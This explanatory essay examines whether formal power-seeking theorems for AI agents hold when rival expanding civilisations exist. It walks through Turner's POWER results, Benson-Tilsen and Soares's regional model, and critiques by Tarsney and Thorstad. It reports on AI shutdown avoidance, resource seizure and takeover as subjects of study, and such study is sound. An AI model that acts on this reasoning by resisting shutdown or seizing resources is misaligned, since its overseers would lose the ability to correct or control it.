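# Do single-agent power-seeking theorems hold in a universe with rival civilisations?

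## What are power-seeking theorems, and why would other civilisations matter to them?

A power-seeking theorem is a mathematical proof that, for most goals or under broad conditions, an agent that acts optimally will pick actions that keep more options open or bring it more resources. An agent is anything that has goals and acts on them, such as a person, a company or an artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety researchers proved the first of these theorems in the 2010s to make precise an older, informal argument that a machine built for almost any purpose would find energy, matter, money and its own survival useful.

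The theorems describe one agent in an environment that follows fixed rules and contains nothing else that plans or retaliates. This assumption hardly matters for a robot alone in a maze, but it matters more when an AI spreads from its home planet across many galaxies, the largest case that the informal argument covers, because another civilisation may be spreading from elsewhere.

### The informal argument

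*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's standard example is a robot that cares only about chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in because it would win no games if someone unplugged it. More computing power would improve its play and more money would pay for chess tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It needs no malice to do these things, because its goal gives no weight to the harm they cause.

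Omohundro extended the reasoning to space. Most resources are there, and an agent that acquires them early can use them for longer and keep others from using them, so it will try to reach any region first. Where someone else already holds the resources, he expected agents to pursue them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. The argument therefore included other agents from early on, both as competitors for resources and as owners of them, but he mostly left open how they would respond.

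The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of his examples is resource acquisition, which he thinks could be unlimited because expansion would eventually take little of an agent's own resources. An agent that could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from the materials it finds, would need only one successful launch to keep expanding. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could then use distant matter for computers and defences. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using new resources to check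 that it really has 32, as long as it had no better use for them. Bostrom thinks the likely result is a sphere of infrastructure that expands at some fraction of the speed of light.

Bostrom assumed here that the expanding agent is a "singleton", meaning that it faces no significant rivals. An agent that started late might find that competitors had already secured everything within reach. And for an AI that is unsure whether other powerful AIs exist, Bostrom wrote, strategic considerations complicate the usual reasons in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, sets the same condition. It describes an "initially unopposed" AI that could make 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips by absorbing all reachable matter, and concludes that such an AI would adopt a different plan only if that plan was expected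 to produce even more paperclips.

The argument requires seizing everything to be better than the alternatives, not just helpful. In Arbital's example, a traveller can get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket, but also by paying someone else $400. How difficult and risky it is to seize everything depends on who resists.

Bostrom's thesis has a related gap. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. That gap comes from an agent's other values, but rivals can create a similar gap even for an agent with no scruples, since holding power may be useful while trying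 to take it provokes a ruinous response.

Two papers did most to turn the informal thesis into mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled a single agent that draws resources from separate regions of a universe. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied which actions are best for most of the goals an agent might have. Most later theorems extend the second approach. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds these results valuable but limited, because they rely on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals and the situations it faces. A proof about one kind of situation only partly supports a thesis about "a wide range of situations". The question here is whether that kind includes a universe with several expanding civilisations.

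### Decisions and games

Readers will need a few terms from decision theory, which the theorems use, and a few from game theory, which deals with the problems that rivals cause.

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's *expected utility* is the average of those numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose launching a probe lowers utility by 0.1 and gives an even chance of reaching and securing a region that adds 1. Launching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 and staying at home has 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility launches. Tarsney stresses that assuming an agent chooses this way doesn't restrict what it wants, since the assumption is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

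A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models a sequence of choices using a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. The agent receives a reward in each state it visits, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A *policy* specifies an action for every state. An *optimal policy* yields at least as much expected discounted reward as any other.

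Suppose an agent can stay at home and earn 1 every year, or move, earn nothing in the first year and earn 2 every year after that. If γ is the agent's discount factor, which is higher for more patient agents, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total and moving is worth 2γ/(1 − γ). The rules and rewards are therefore enough to calculate an optimal policy for any given γ. The agent does better by moving if γ is above one half and by staying if it is below.

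In a *game*, by contrast, what each participant gets depends on what the others choose. For example, suppose two mining companies must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to send a ship to the same asteroid. The ore is worth 10 and a voyage costs 6. A company that goes alone makes 4. If both go, they split the ore and each loses 1. A company that stays home gets 0.

A *best response* is the strategy that does best for one participant, given what the others do. Here, a company's best response is to go if its rival stays at home and to stay if its rival goes. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no participant gains by changing strategy alone. This game has two equilibria in which exactly one company goes, and a third in which each company goes with probability 0.8, which makes going and staying worth the same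 on average.

Neither company has an optimal action until we specify what the other will do. If the second company had already launched its ship and would not turn back, the first would face an ordinary decision and would stay at home. The situation is a game because each company is trying to predict what the other will do.

### Why rivals in space are hard to plan for

Expansion into space has some features that make this kind of reasoning unusually awkward. The first is how much there is to gain. The universe's accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part that we could still influence the "affectable universe" and counts about 20 billion galaxies in it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 10 billion galaxies, each with roughly 100 billion stars. It also estimates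 that the first step, accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, would take at least as much energy as the Sun emits in some fraction of a minute. This minimum leaves out building the probes and slowing them down, but it suggests that launch energy alone would not deter an advanced civilisation.

The second feature is the speed of light, which limits how fast both ships and warnings can travel. Suppose a rival sets out from a galaxy one billion light years away at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, light from its departure arrives after a billion years, and its probes arrive about 110 million years later. At 99% of the speed of light, the gap is about 10 million years. For most of the rival's journey, the civilisation in its path cannot know that it has left. The same limit favours whoever moves first, since others may be unable to intercept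 an expansion already under way.

An empty sky is only weak evidence of an empty universe. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) explains that if such civilisations expand fast, much of the space we can see must be free of them, because any that had started there would have reached us already. The model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) supports a similar conclusion. In this model, "grabby" civilisations spread at a common speed, visibly change the volumes they control, and stop only where they meet one another. By the average date at which such a civilisation appears, others already control between a third and a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would see large, noticeable patches in the sky. We see none, so grabby civilisations, if they exist, must expand very fast.

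That inference assumes the patches would be visible, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges. Machine industry might spread with a much fainter signature, and if so, the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence. These models support the claim that a civilisation about to expand could not safely conclude from its telescopes that it was alone, but they are not evidence that rivals exist.

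A civilisation may also meet a rival that started expanding earlier. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) works out what a young civilisation can still claim if it can already see another one spreading. Raising the practical speed limit for everyone helps the newcomer only up to a certain value. Beyond that, the newcomer ends up with less, because the older civilisation has been expanding at the higher speed for longer. A newcomer that sees two expanding domains in well-separated parts of the sky can even be trapped between them.

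Distance can also cut an expanding civilisation off from its own colonies. In the scenario of *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), a civilisation spreads at close to the speed of light, and most of the volume it finally occupies is so far away that colonies there can never send a signal home. A government on the home planet could not supervise these colonies or correct their mistakes, so they would have to carry their policy towards other civilisations with them. For any expanding civilisation, there may also be others so far away that it can never meet, fight or trade with them.

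### Ten regions in a row

In a toy example, ten equal regions lie in a row, numbered 1 to 10 from the left. Holding a region adds 1 to an expander's payoff, and claiming one subtracts 0.1. Expander A sits at the left end and expander B at the right.

Without B, the problem is trivial. Every region brings A a net gain of 0.9, so A does best by claiming all ten, for a net gain of 9. This is a simple version of the informal argument, and it assumes that A knows the values and costs, that nobody contests a claim, that nobody reacts to how far A has expanded, and that A's decisions have no bearing on what happens elsewhere. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows which of them the answer "all ten" depends on.

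With B back in the row, A has three alternatives to unlimited acquisition. Each can occur without the others, though people often group them under words like "peaceful".

*Restraint* means leaving resources unclaimed that would be worth taking if no one else existed. A shows restraint if it stops after region 4 because it fears that a longer frontier would attract attention, and region 5 stays unclaimed. If claiming region 5 took 1.2 in resources, leaving it unclaimed would not be restraint, because A would skip it even in an empty universe.

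*Territorial division* means that each expander takes what lies on its side of a border and does not fight for the rest. Suppose A holds regions 1 to 5 and B holds 6 to 10. Each nets 4.5, and no region is left empty. This need not involve restraint or goodwill. A and B may detest each other and stop at the middle only because the next region would take more resources to conquer than it is worth.

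*Cooperation* means that each side does something for the other's goals under an arrangement, or in the expectation, that the other will do the same. A and B might settle all ten regions together, with no border or empty land, and share the net 9. Cooperation need not come from kindness. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only as long as trade brings it more than force would. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made a similar comparison central to whether an AI would attack humanity. He argued that if the AI is not confident of winning, an attack is less likely to succeed and the AI also has less reason to try one, because cooperation looks better.

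All three can occur together. A and B might agree to leave regions 5 and 6 empty as a buffer, with A to its left and B to its right. Each then nets 3.6, 0.9 less than under the simple border. The agreement makes sense only if the buffer saves each of them at least that much in defence or in the risk of war.

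## What do the theorems about keeping options open prove?

Expander A wanted all ten regions because every region added 1 to its payoff. An agent with a different goal might find most of them worthless, so the example supports no conclusion about agents in general. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the environment and varying the goal. They start with an MDP with finitely many states and no rewards, then work out which actions would be optimal under most ways of assigning rewards.

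For example, suppose an agent on a spacecraft will settle permanently on one planet. It can fly to a small star system, which contains only planet 1, or to a large one, which contains planets 2, 3 and 4, and it cannot switch systems later. The agent's goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. An outside observer who does not know the list tries to predict which system the agent will choose.

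### How to calculate POWER

Let V<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) be the total discounted reward that an agent with goal R collects if it starts in state s and acts optimally. Averaging this number over many goals gives a rough idea of how useful it is to be in s when nobody knows what the agent wants. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to the average. They subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and cannot influence it. They also multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient. The result is their measure of power:

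POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E stands for the average over some chosen distribution of goals.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the small system moves to planet 1 in the next step and stays there. If the planet's reward is r, the agent collects 0.9r, then 0.81r, then 0.729r and so on, which adds up to 9r. Multiplying by (1 − 0.9)/0.9, or 1/9, gives r, so POWER is a kind of average reward per step. The average value of r is 1/2, so the POWER of being in the small system is 1/2. In the large system, the agent can pick the best of three planets. The highest of three such random rewards is 3/4 on average, so the POWER there is 3/4.

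One action "seeks POWER" more than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. Flying to the large system seeks POWER in this sense, although it gives the agent no control over anyone else. The term means only that the agent ends up better placed to achieve a range of goals.

But the answer depends on the distribution. If the observer is sure that the agent cares only about planet 1, the small system has more POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that almost any state, including one where the agent has been switched off, has the most POWER under some distribution. A claim about "most goals" therefore needs a way of counting goals that does not depend on choosing a convenient distribution.

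### Shuffling the rewards

They solve this by counting goals in groups. For example, one goal might assign rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to planets 1 to 4. Shuffling these four numbers among the planets produces 24 different goals, which Turner and colleagues call an *orbit*. If the agent is so patient that rewards along the way make no difference, it flies to whichever system has the planet worth 10. The planet worth 10 is planet 1 in 6 of the 24 goals and one of the three planets in the large system in the other 18.

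One action is better than another for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many goals strictly favour it as strictly favour the other. The full theorem covers shuffles of rewards among all the states, including those the agent only passes through, and it holds for every discount rate.

The proof pairs each goal that strictly favours the small system with a goal that favours the large one. Swapping the rewards of planets 1 and 2, and the rewards for being in the two systems, produces the partner. After the swap, flying to the large system is worth at least what flying to the small one was worth before, because the agent can land on planet 2 and collect the same rewards. Flying to the small system is now worth what the trip to planet 2 used to be worth, which was less than the small system's old value, so the preference has reversed. The swap never turns two different goals into the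 same one, so each goal has its own partner and those that favour the small system can never be in the majority.

The argument requires the large system to contain a *copy* of the small system's options. This means that after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, everything the agent could do by going to the small system is also possible by going to the large one. Having more options is not enough. Suppose planet 4 does not exist and landings in the large system are unreliable. An agent that aims for planet 2 or planet 3 lands there with probability 0.7 and otherwise lands on the other one. The large system still offers two options and the small system only one. There are three goals that give a reward of 1 to two of the planets and 0 to the third. The small system is better for the two goals that reward planet 1, because it guarantees a reward of 1 while the large system offers an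 expected reward of at most 0.7. The large system is better only for the goal that rewards planets 2 and 3. No relabelling can turn a certain landing into a 70:30 gamble, so the theorem does not apply.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness of this kind can make their conditions hard to meet. The philosopher Gallow similarly notes that if an early action gives an agent more choices later, more plans include that action, so it is more likely to belong to the best plan. But such plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow does not know which effect will be stronger in a particular decision.

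The conditions are easier to satisfy for an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, because it is enough to compare where the agent could end up. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other final situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally avoid being switched off, if they could, whenever shutdown is a single state with no way out.

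Even so, the action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a position from which the agent can reach three final states, and another leads to a position from which it can reach only two of those three. With evenly distributed rewards, the POWER of these positions is 3/4 and 2/3. Yet the action that leads to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for any agent whose favourite is one of the two shared states. POWER is an average, so a large gain for a minority of goals can outweigh a small loss for the majority. An expander could face the same problem if it spends a long time building general capabilities it turns out not to need.

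### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument does not depend on optimality. It requires only *retargetability*, meaning that changing some setting of the decision procedure, such as its utility function, redirects its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

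Suppose a procedure favours outcomes in set A under some settings and outcomes in set B under others. Suppose also that there are n ways of shuffling the settings, each of which turns any setting that favours A into one that favours B, and that these never produce the same setting twice. Then in every orbit, settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1, so at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in the orbit favour B or are neutral. In the spacecraft example, planet 1 can swap rewards with planet 2, 3 or 4, so n is 3 and the share is at least three quarters. This matches the count of 18 in 24, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

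Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three outcomes. The ghost kills the player, or the player survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which makes six possible utility functions. The table shows how likely the player is to survive under four decision procedures. A maximiser picks the best outcome and a minimiser picks the worst. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility.

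| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer | Boltzmann-rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | over 0.999 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | over 0.999 |

The maximiser and the minimiser each survive under four of the six utility functions, although their goals are opposite. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive. Making an agent less ambitious therefore doesn't remove the tendency, as long as its choices depend on the expected utility of the outcomes. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its settings, but such an agent would be useless for any other task.

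The result also covers some training methods. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple, an older learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room. Changing the rewards for collecting items cannot redirect it to other rooms, so it is not retargetable in this way. An algorithm that explores better can learn to leave if the valuable items are elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable and so produce agents with stronger power-seeking tendencies.

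They also list cases in which the result is irrelevant or harmless. The AI may share human interests, its decisions may not be retargetable, or they may be retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes. They do not yet see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent can only partly observe. A universe with distant rivals may be such an environment, since an expander cannot see whether another civilisation has recently set out towards it.

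### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree rather than using streams of rewards. The tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and it ends in a set of final outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a *lottery*. On this view, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

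He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The distribution can take any form that rules out no utility function and makes each assignment of utilities as likely as any reshuffling of it. The agent must also prefer some outcomes to others. In the sense most relevant here, power is a convergent goal if such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position under every such distribution.

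Whether this is true depends on what "larger" means. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, the random agent is more likely to choose it, but may have no use for the extra lotteries. The result is stronger if the set is larger in every direction, so that the agent can improve on any lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability to whatever outcome it prefers. The random agent then chooses the more powerful position with probability 1, and will even run some risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect, though treating them as useful for every goal is an idealisation.

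The result becomes weaker if the comparison allows relabelling. Suppose one option gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The alternative lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels X and Y turns the first lottery into the original option, so the alternative contains a copy of that option plus an extra lottery. But any agent that prefers X to Y takes the original option, any agent that prefers Y to X takes the alternative, and both preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery increases the agent's power but doesn't make agents any more likely to choose the alternative.

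Many pairs of positions cannot be ranked at all. Tarsney's Proposition 5 proves that no ranking that covers every pair of positions can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two options, which are easiest to follow with ten possible outcomes:

- A *veto* lets the agent rule out one outcome. The other nine then each have a probability of 1/9.
- A *boost* lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 3/12. The other nine then each have a probability of 1/12.

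An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the tenth a utility of 0. With a veto, it rules out the bad outcome and has an expected utility of 1. With a boost, it favours one of the good outcomes and has an expected utility of 3/12 + 8/12 = 11/12, so it prefers the veto. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and all the others 0. A veto gives it 1/9 and a boost gives it 3/12, so it prefers the boost.

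Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which almost all agents are easy to please, and others in which almost all are hard to please. In Turner and colleagues' terms, every goal in one orbit favours the veto and every goal in another favours the boost, so neither option is better for most goals. A numerical score for power would not help. One candidate Tarsney mentions is the average, over all possible events, of the highest probability an agent can give to each event. In this example the score is about 0.56 for the veto and 0.58 for the boost, yet an easy-to-please agent still takes the veto.

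An expander might face a similar choice between fortifying the regions it already holds and sending out more probes. Fortifying mostly protects against the worst outcomes, and more probes raise the chance of the best ones. If its goals are easy to satisfy, it may well prefer to fortify. If an observer knew nothing about those goals, calling one plan "more powerful" would not help them predict its choice.

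### When near-absolute power is in reach

Tarsney thinks these gaps matter less for an agent that could acquire *absolute power*, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes their expected utility only slightly. The theorems should therefore be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless it can already expect a very good outcome or would have to sacrifice a great deal to gain that power.

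The theorems may predict rather little in a multipolar world, one with several powerful actors. Even the strongest actor there cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and trying to gain more power is usually risky and means giving up other things. Tarsney compares this with human society, where someone who seeks power may have to give up a quiet private life.

He leaves it to future research to calculate how often a random agent would seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and a lot to lose. A simple case is easy to work out. Suppose an agent can accept one known outcome or make a bid for power that, if it succeeds, lets the agent choose among nine others. The ten utilities are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a failed bid gives the agent 0. The best of the nine is 0.9 on average, so if the bid succeeds with probability q, its expected utility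 averages 0.9q across agents. Because the known outcome's utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 0.9q is also the share of agents for whom the bid is the better choice. If success is certain, 90% of agents make the bid, but if the chance is one half, only 45% do. Once the risk of failure is above 4/9, or about 44%, most agents prefer the known outcome, even though the benefits of success are the same.

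Tarsney's definition also does not require power to be *rivalrous*, meaning that one agent can have more only if another has less, and he leaves open when it is. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that they would all accept anything any one of them suggested. Each could then bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power. If they want different toppings and won't give way, nobody can be sure of getting a particular pizza unless the others are unable to prevent it. By this reasoning, two expanders that can never reach each other could both be very powerful, but two that want the same region for different purposes could not both fully control it.

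Turner and colleagues leave the same gap. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. They define POWER for a single agent, and researchers have since extended it to several players.

### How much power is enough?

Every theorem so far compares options that an agent already has, and none implies that an agent should keep acquiring things without limit. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the average, over all goals, of the highest reward available anywhere. With evenly distributed rewards and a free choice among k final states, POWER is k/(k + 1). It is 0.9 with nine states and 0.99 with 99 states, so eleven times as many options add only 0.09. Even a small loss of reward in getting the extra options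 could outweigh that gain.

Expanders may still want every region if their goals add up the value of each one, as in the row of ten, where the tenth region is worth as much as the first. But the reason to take everything then comes from the assumption that payoffs add up, not from the value of keeping options open, so the regional model needs separate attention.

Keeping options open can be a reason to leave things alone. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Their theorem suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce the robot's options. An agent that might need a star's fuel later has a similar reason not to burn it now. Whether the agent should claim the star depends on what it would have to give up to do so and who else might use the star.

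Thorstad's criticism centres on degree. He distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what it will pursue, and both from what it will pursue to a catastrophic degree, meaning far enough to disempower humanity permanently if it succeeds. Most people pursue some kind of power, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI is an existential threat needs the claim that AI will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad thinks the theorems do not establish it. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier and longer paper by Thorstad, raises five challenges to several power-seeking theorems, including the one based on the regional model. The 2026 paper concentrates on three objections to Turner and colleagues.

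He first objects that their results are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would make an AI with a goal that threatened humanity harder to stop, but it doesn't show that an AI would have such a goal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. A defender can reply that an agent may need resources to protect itself from whoever could switch it off. This is plausible, but the amount it needs then depends on how strong and how hostile the others are, which the theorems don't address.

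Thorstad's second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most goals. If we accept this, designers can easily make AIs harmless by adding a Dreamland. We might instead reject it because a sensible agent would see no important difference between one sheep-counting state and another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument about shutdown also loses its support.

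A defender of the theorems should probably count only differences that agents are likely to care about. If an agent cares about what exists in many separate places, it can bring about far more distinct outcomes by controlling those places than by dreaming. The conclusion then holds for agents of that kind, but it requires an assumption about what agents want, which shuffling the rewards was meant to avoid.

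The third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a robber, because his values did not come from a random draw. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one. He expects the same of a superintelligent AI that can learn morality from reasonable, if imperfect, training data.

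Turner and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify good goals and that some goals in an orbit may be more likely than others, but they think it could still be hard to find goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about how training shapes an AI's goals, which no theorem about orbits can settle. The objection is weaker for an expander from another galaxy, because we know nothing about how its goals arose. Counting goals may then be one of the few methods available, but not knowing how likely each goal is doesn't show that they are all equally likely.

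Defenders have a better answer on the question of degree, but it depends on takeover being easy. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the classic argument for AI risk depends heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If an agent can take everything with almost no effort and is almost certain to succeed, even a slight preference for more resources is reason enough to do it, unless the agent has some other value that opposes it. Without that assumption, the agent has to weigh more complicated trade-offs. An expander that faces a rival of similar strength cannot take over so easily, although it may be able to in regions the rival cannot reach.

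## What does the theorem about seizing resources region by region prove?

Turner and colleagues' theorems count options and leave out matter, energy and territory. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regional model includes them, so it comes closest to describing an expander. The agent's total payoff is the sum of what it gets from each region, as in the row of ten.

### Regions and resources

The model divides the universe into n regions. Each region is in one of finitely many states, and a *transition function* determines its next state from its current state and the agent's action there. The agent also has a pool of resources. At each time step it allocates resources from the pool to regions, and the resources allocated to a region determine which actions it can take there. A second function determines the resources that come back. Unallocated resources stay in the pool.

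The term "resources" covers energy and matter, as well as machines and techniques that make new actions possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by assuming that the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until it has obtained and spent the resources the journey requires.

The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

U = U<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) + U<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) + … + U<sub>n</sub>(s<sub>n</sub>)

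Here s<sub>i</sub> is the final state of region i. U depends only on these final states, so earlier events and resources left in the pool at the end add nothing to it. The agent picks a plan that makes U as large as its resources allow. It is *indifferent* to a region if U<sub>i</sub> is the same for every state of that region. Its only reason to act in such a region is to get resources for use elsewhere.

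### From one optimal plan to all of them

Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of utility from each telescope it runs at home, and it has enough fuel for two. A nearby asteroid, which the agent doesn't otherwise care about, holds enough fuel for one more. The agent owns a reusable mining drill.

A *null action*, such as leaving the asteroid alone, brings in no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources that went into it, and at least one action brings in something new. Mining is a cheap lunch because the agent gets back the drill and gains the fuel. It would be a *free lunch* if it required no drill or other resources.

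Theorem 1 concerns an agent that has an optimal plan and is indifferent to what happens in one region. If that region contains a cheap lunch that uses only resources the plan does not need elsewhere, then *some* optimal plan includes a non-null action there. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original plan. The agent never has fewer resources than before, so it can still do everything it intended in the other regions. Since it doesn't care what happens in this one, the new plan is just as good, though it may be no better. For example, if the agent has room for only two telescopes, extra fuel is useless, and mining the asteroid is only as good as leaving it alone.

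Theorem 2 covers *every* optimal plan, but it requires the resources to be useful. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from this one. If some plan for the other regions is worth more than u, and a cheap lunch in this region supplies the extra resources in time for that plan, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in this region, because any plan without one gets at most u from the other regions. For example, an agent with room for three telescopes can get a utility of 2 without mining and 3 with it, so every optimal plan involves mining. If the fuel would arrive too late to use, the theorem doesn't apply.

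Theorem 3 extends this to agents that do care about the region. If Δ is the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states, the conclusion still holds when the extra resources raise utility elsewhere above u + Δ. An agent that loses 0.4 by spoiling the asteroid still mines it, because 3 is more than 2 + 0.4. If the agent loses 1.5, the condition fails, because 3 is less than 2 + 1.5, and in this example the agent leaves the asteroid alone.

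Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate cheap lunches with solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later. But their definition strictly excludes such investments, because each action must immediately return the resources put into it. It also excludes a probe that burns its fuel a million years before it arrives. This hardly weakens Theorem 2, since the same proof works for any plan that the agent has enough resources to carry out and that beats every plan without the region's resources.

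A more important limitation is that the theorems guarantee only one non-null action. An agent that takes a single bucket of fuel and never returns is consistent with all three theorems. The paper says that under very general assumptions, rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but its support for "all" comes from an example, not from the theorems.

### The Bit Universe

In the example, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe, each region contains m bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, summed over all regions.

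Suppose each region has four bits. The agent gives region h a weight of 0 and two other regions a weight of 1. Those two regions contain three 1s and five 0s between them, and the agent starts with no energy. If it leaves h alone, it can burn two of the 0s for energy and turn two others into 1s, for a total of five 1s. If it burns all four bits in h, it can turn four 0s into 1s, for a total of seven. It can also reach seven by burning three bits in h and one 0 elsewhere. If it leaves two bits in h unburned, it can reach at most six. Every optimal plan therefore burns at least three of the four bits in h.

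Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this in general. If the other regions have positive weights and start with at least m 0s between them, every optimal plan burns all the bits in h or all but one. The 0s ensure that the agent has enough uses for the energy. If the other regions had only one 0, the agent could change it to a 1 by burning one bit in h and would have no reason to burn the rest. The result therefore depends on the agent having a use for at least as much energy as h can supply.

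Giving h a positive weight doesn't protect it. Every optimal plan then leaves at most one 0 there, because if two were left, the agent could burn one to turn the other into a 1. Whether an existing 1 survives depends on the rest of the universe. Suppose there is a 1 in a region with weight 1 and a 0 in a region with weight 3. The agent burns the 1 to fix the 0, for a net gain of 2. But if there is also a 0 in a region with weight 2, the agent burns that instead and keeps the 1, even though the 1 is in the region it values least. If people live in h and want their bits arranged as 0110, they probably won't get that arrangement in either case.

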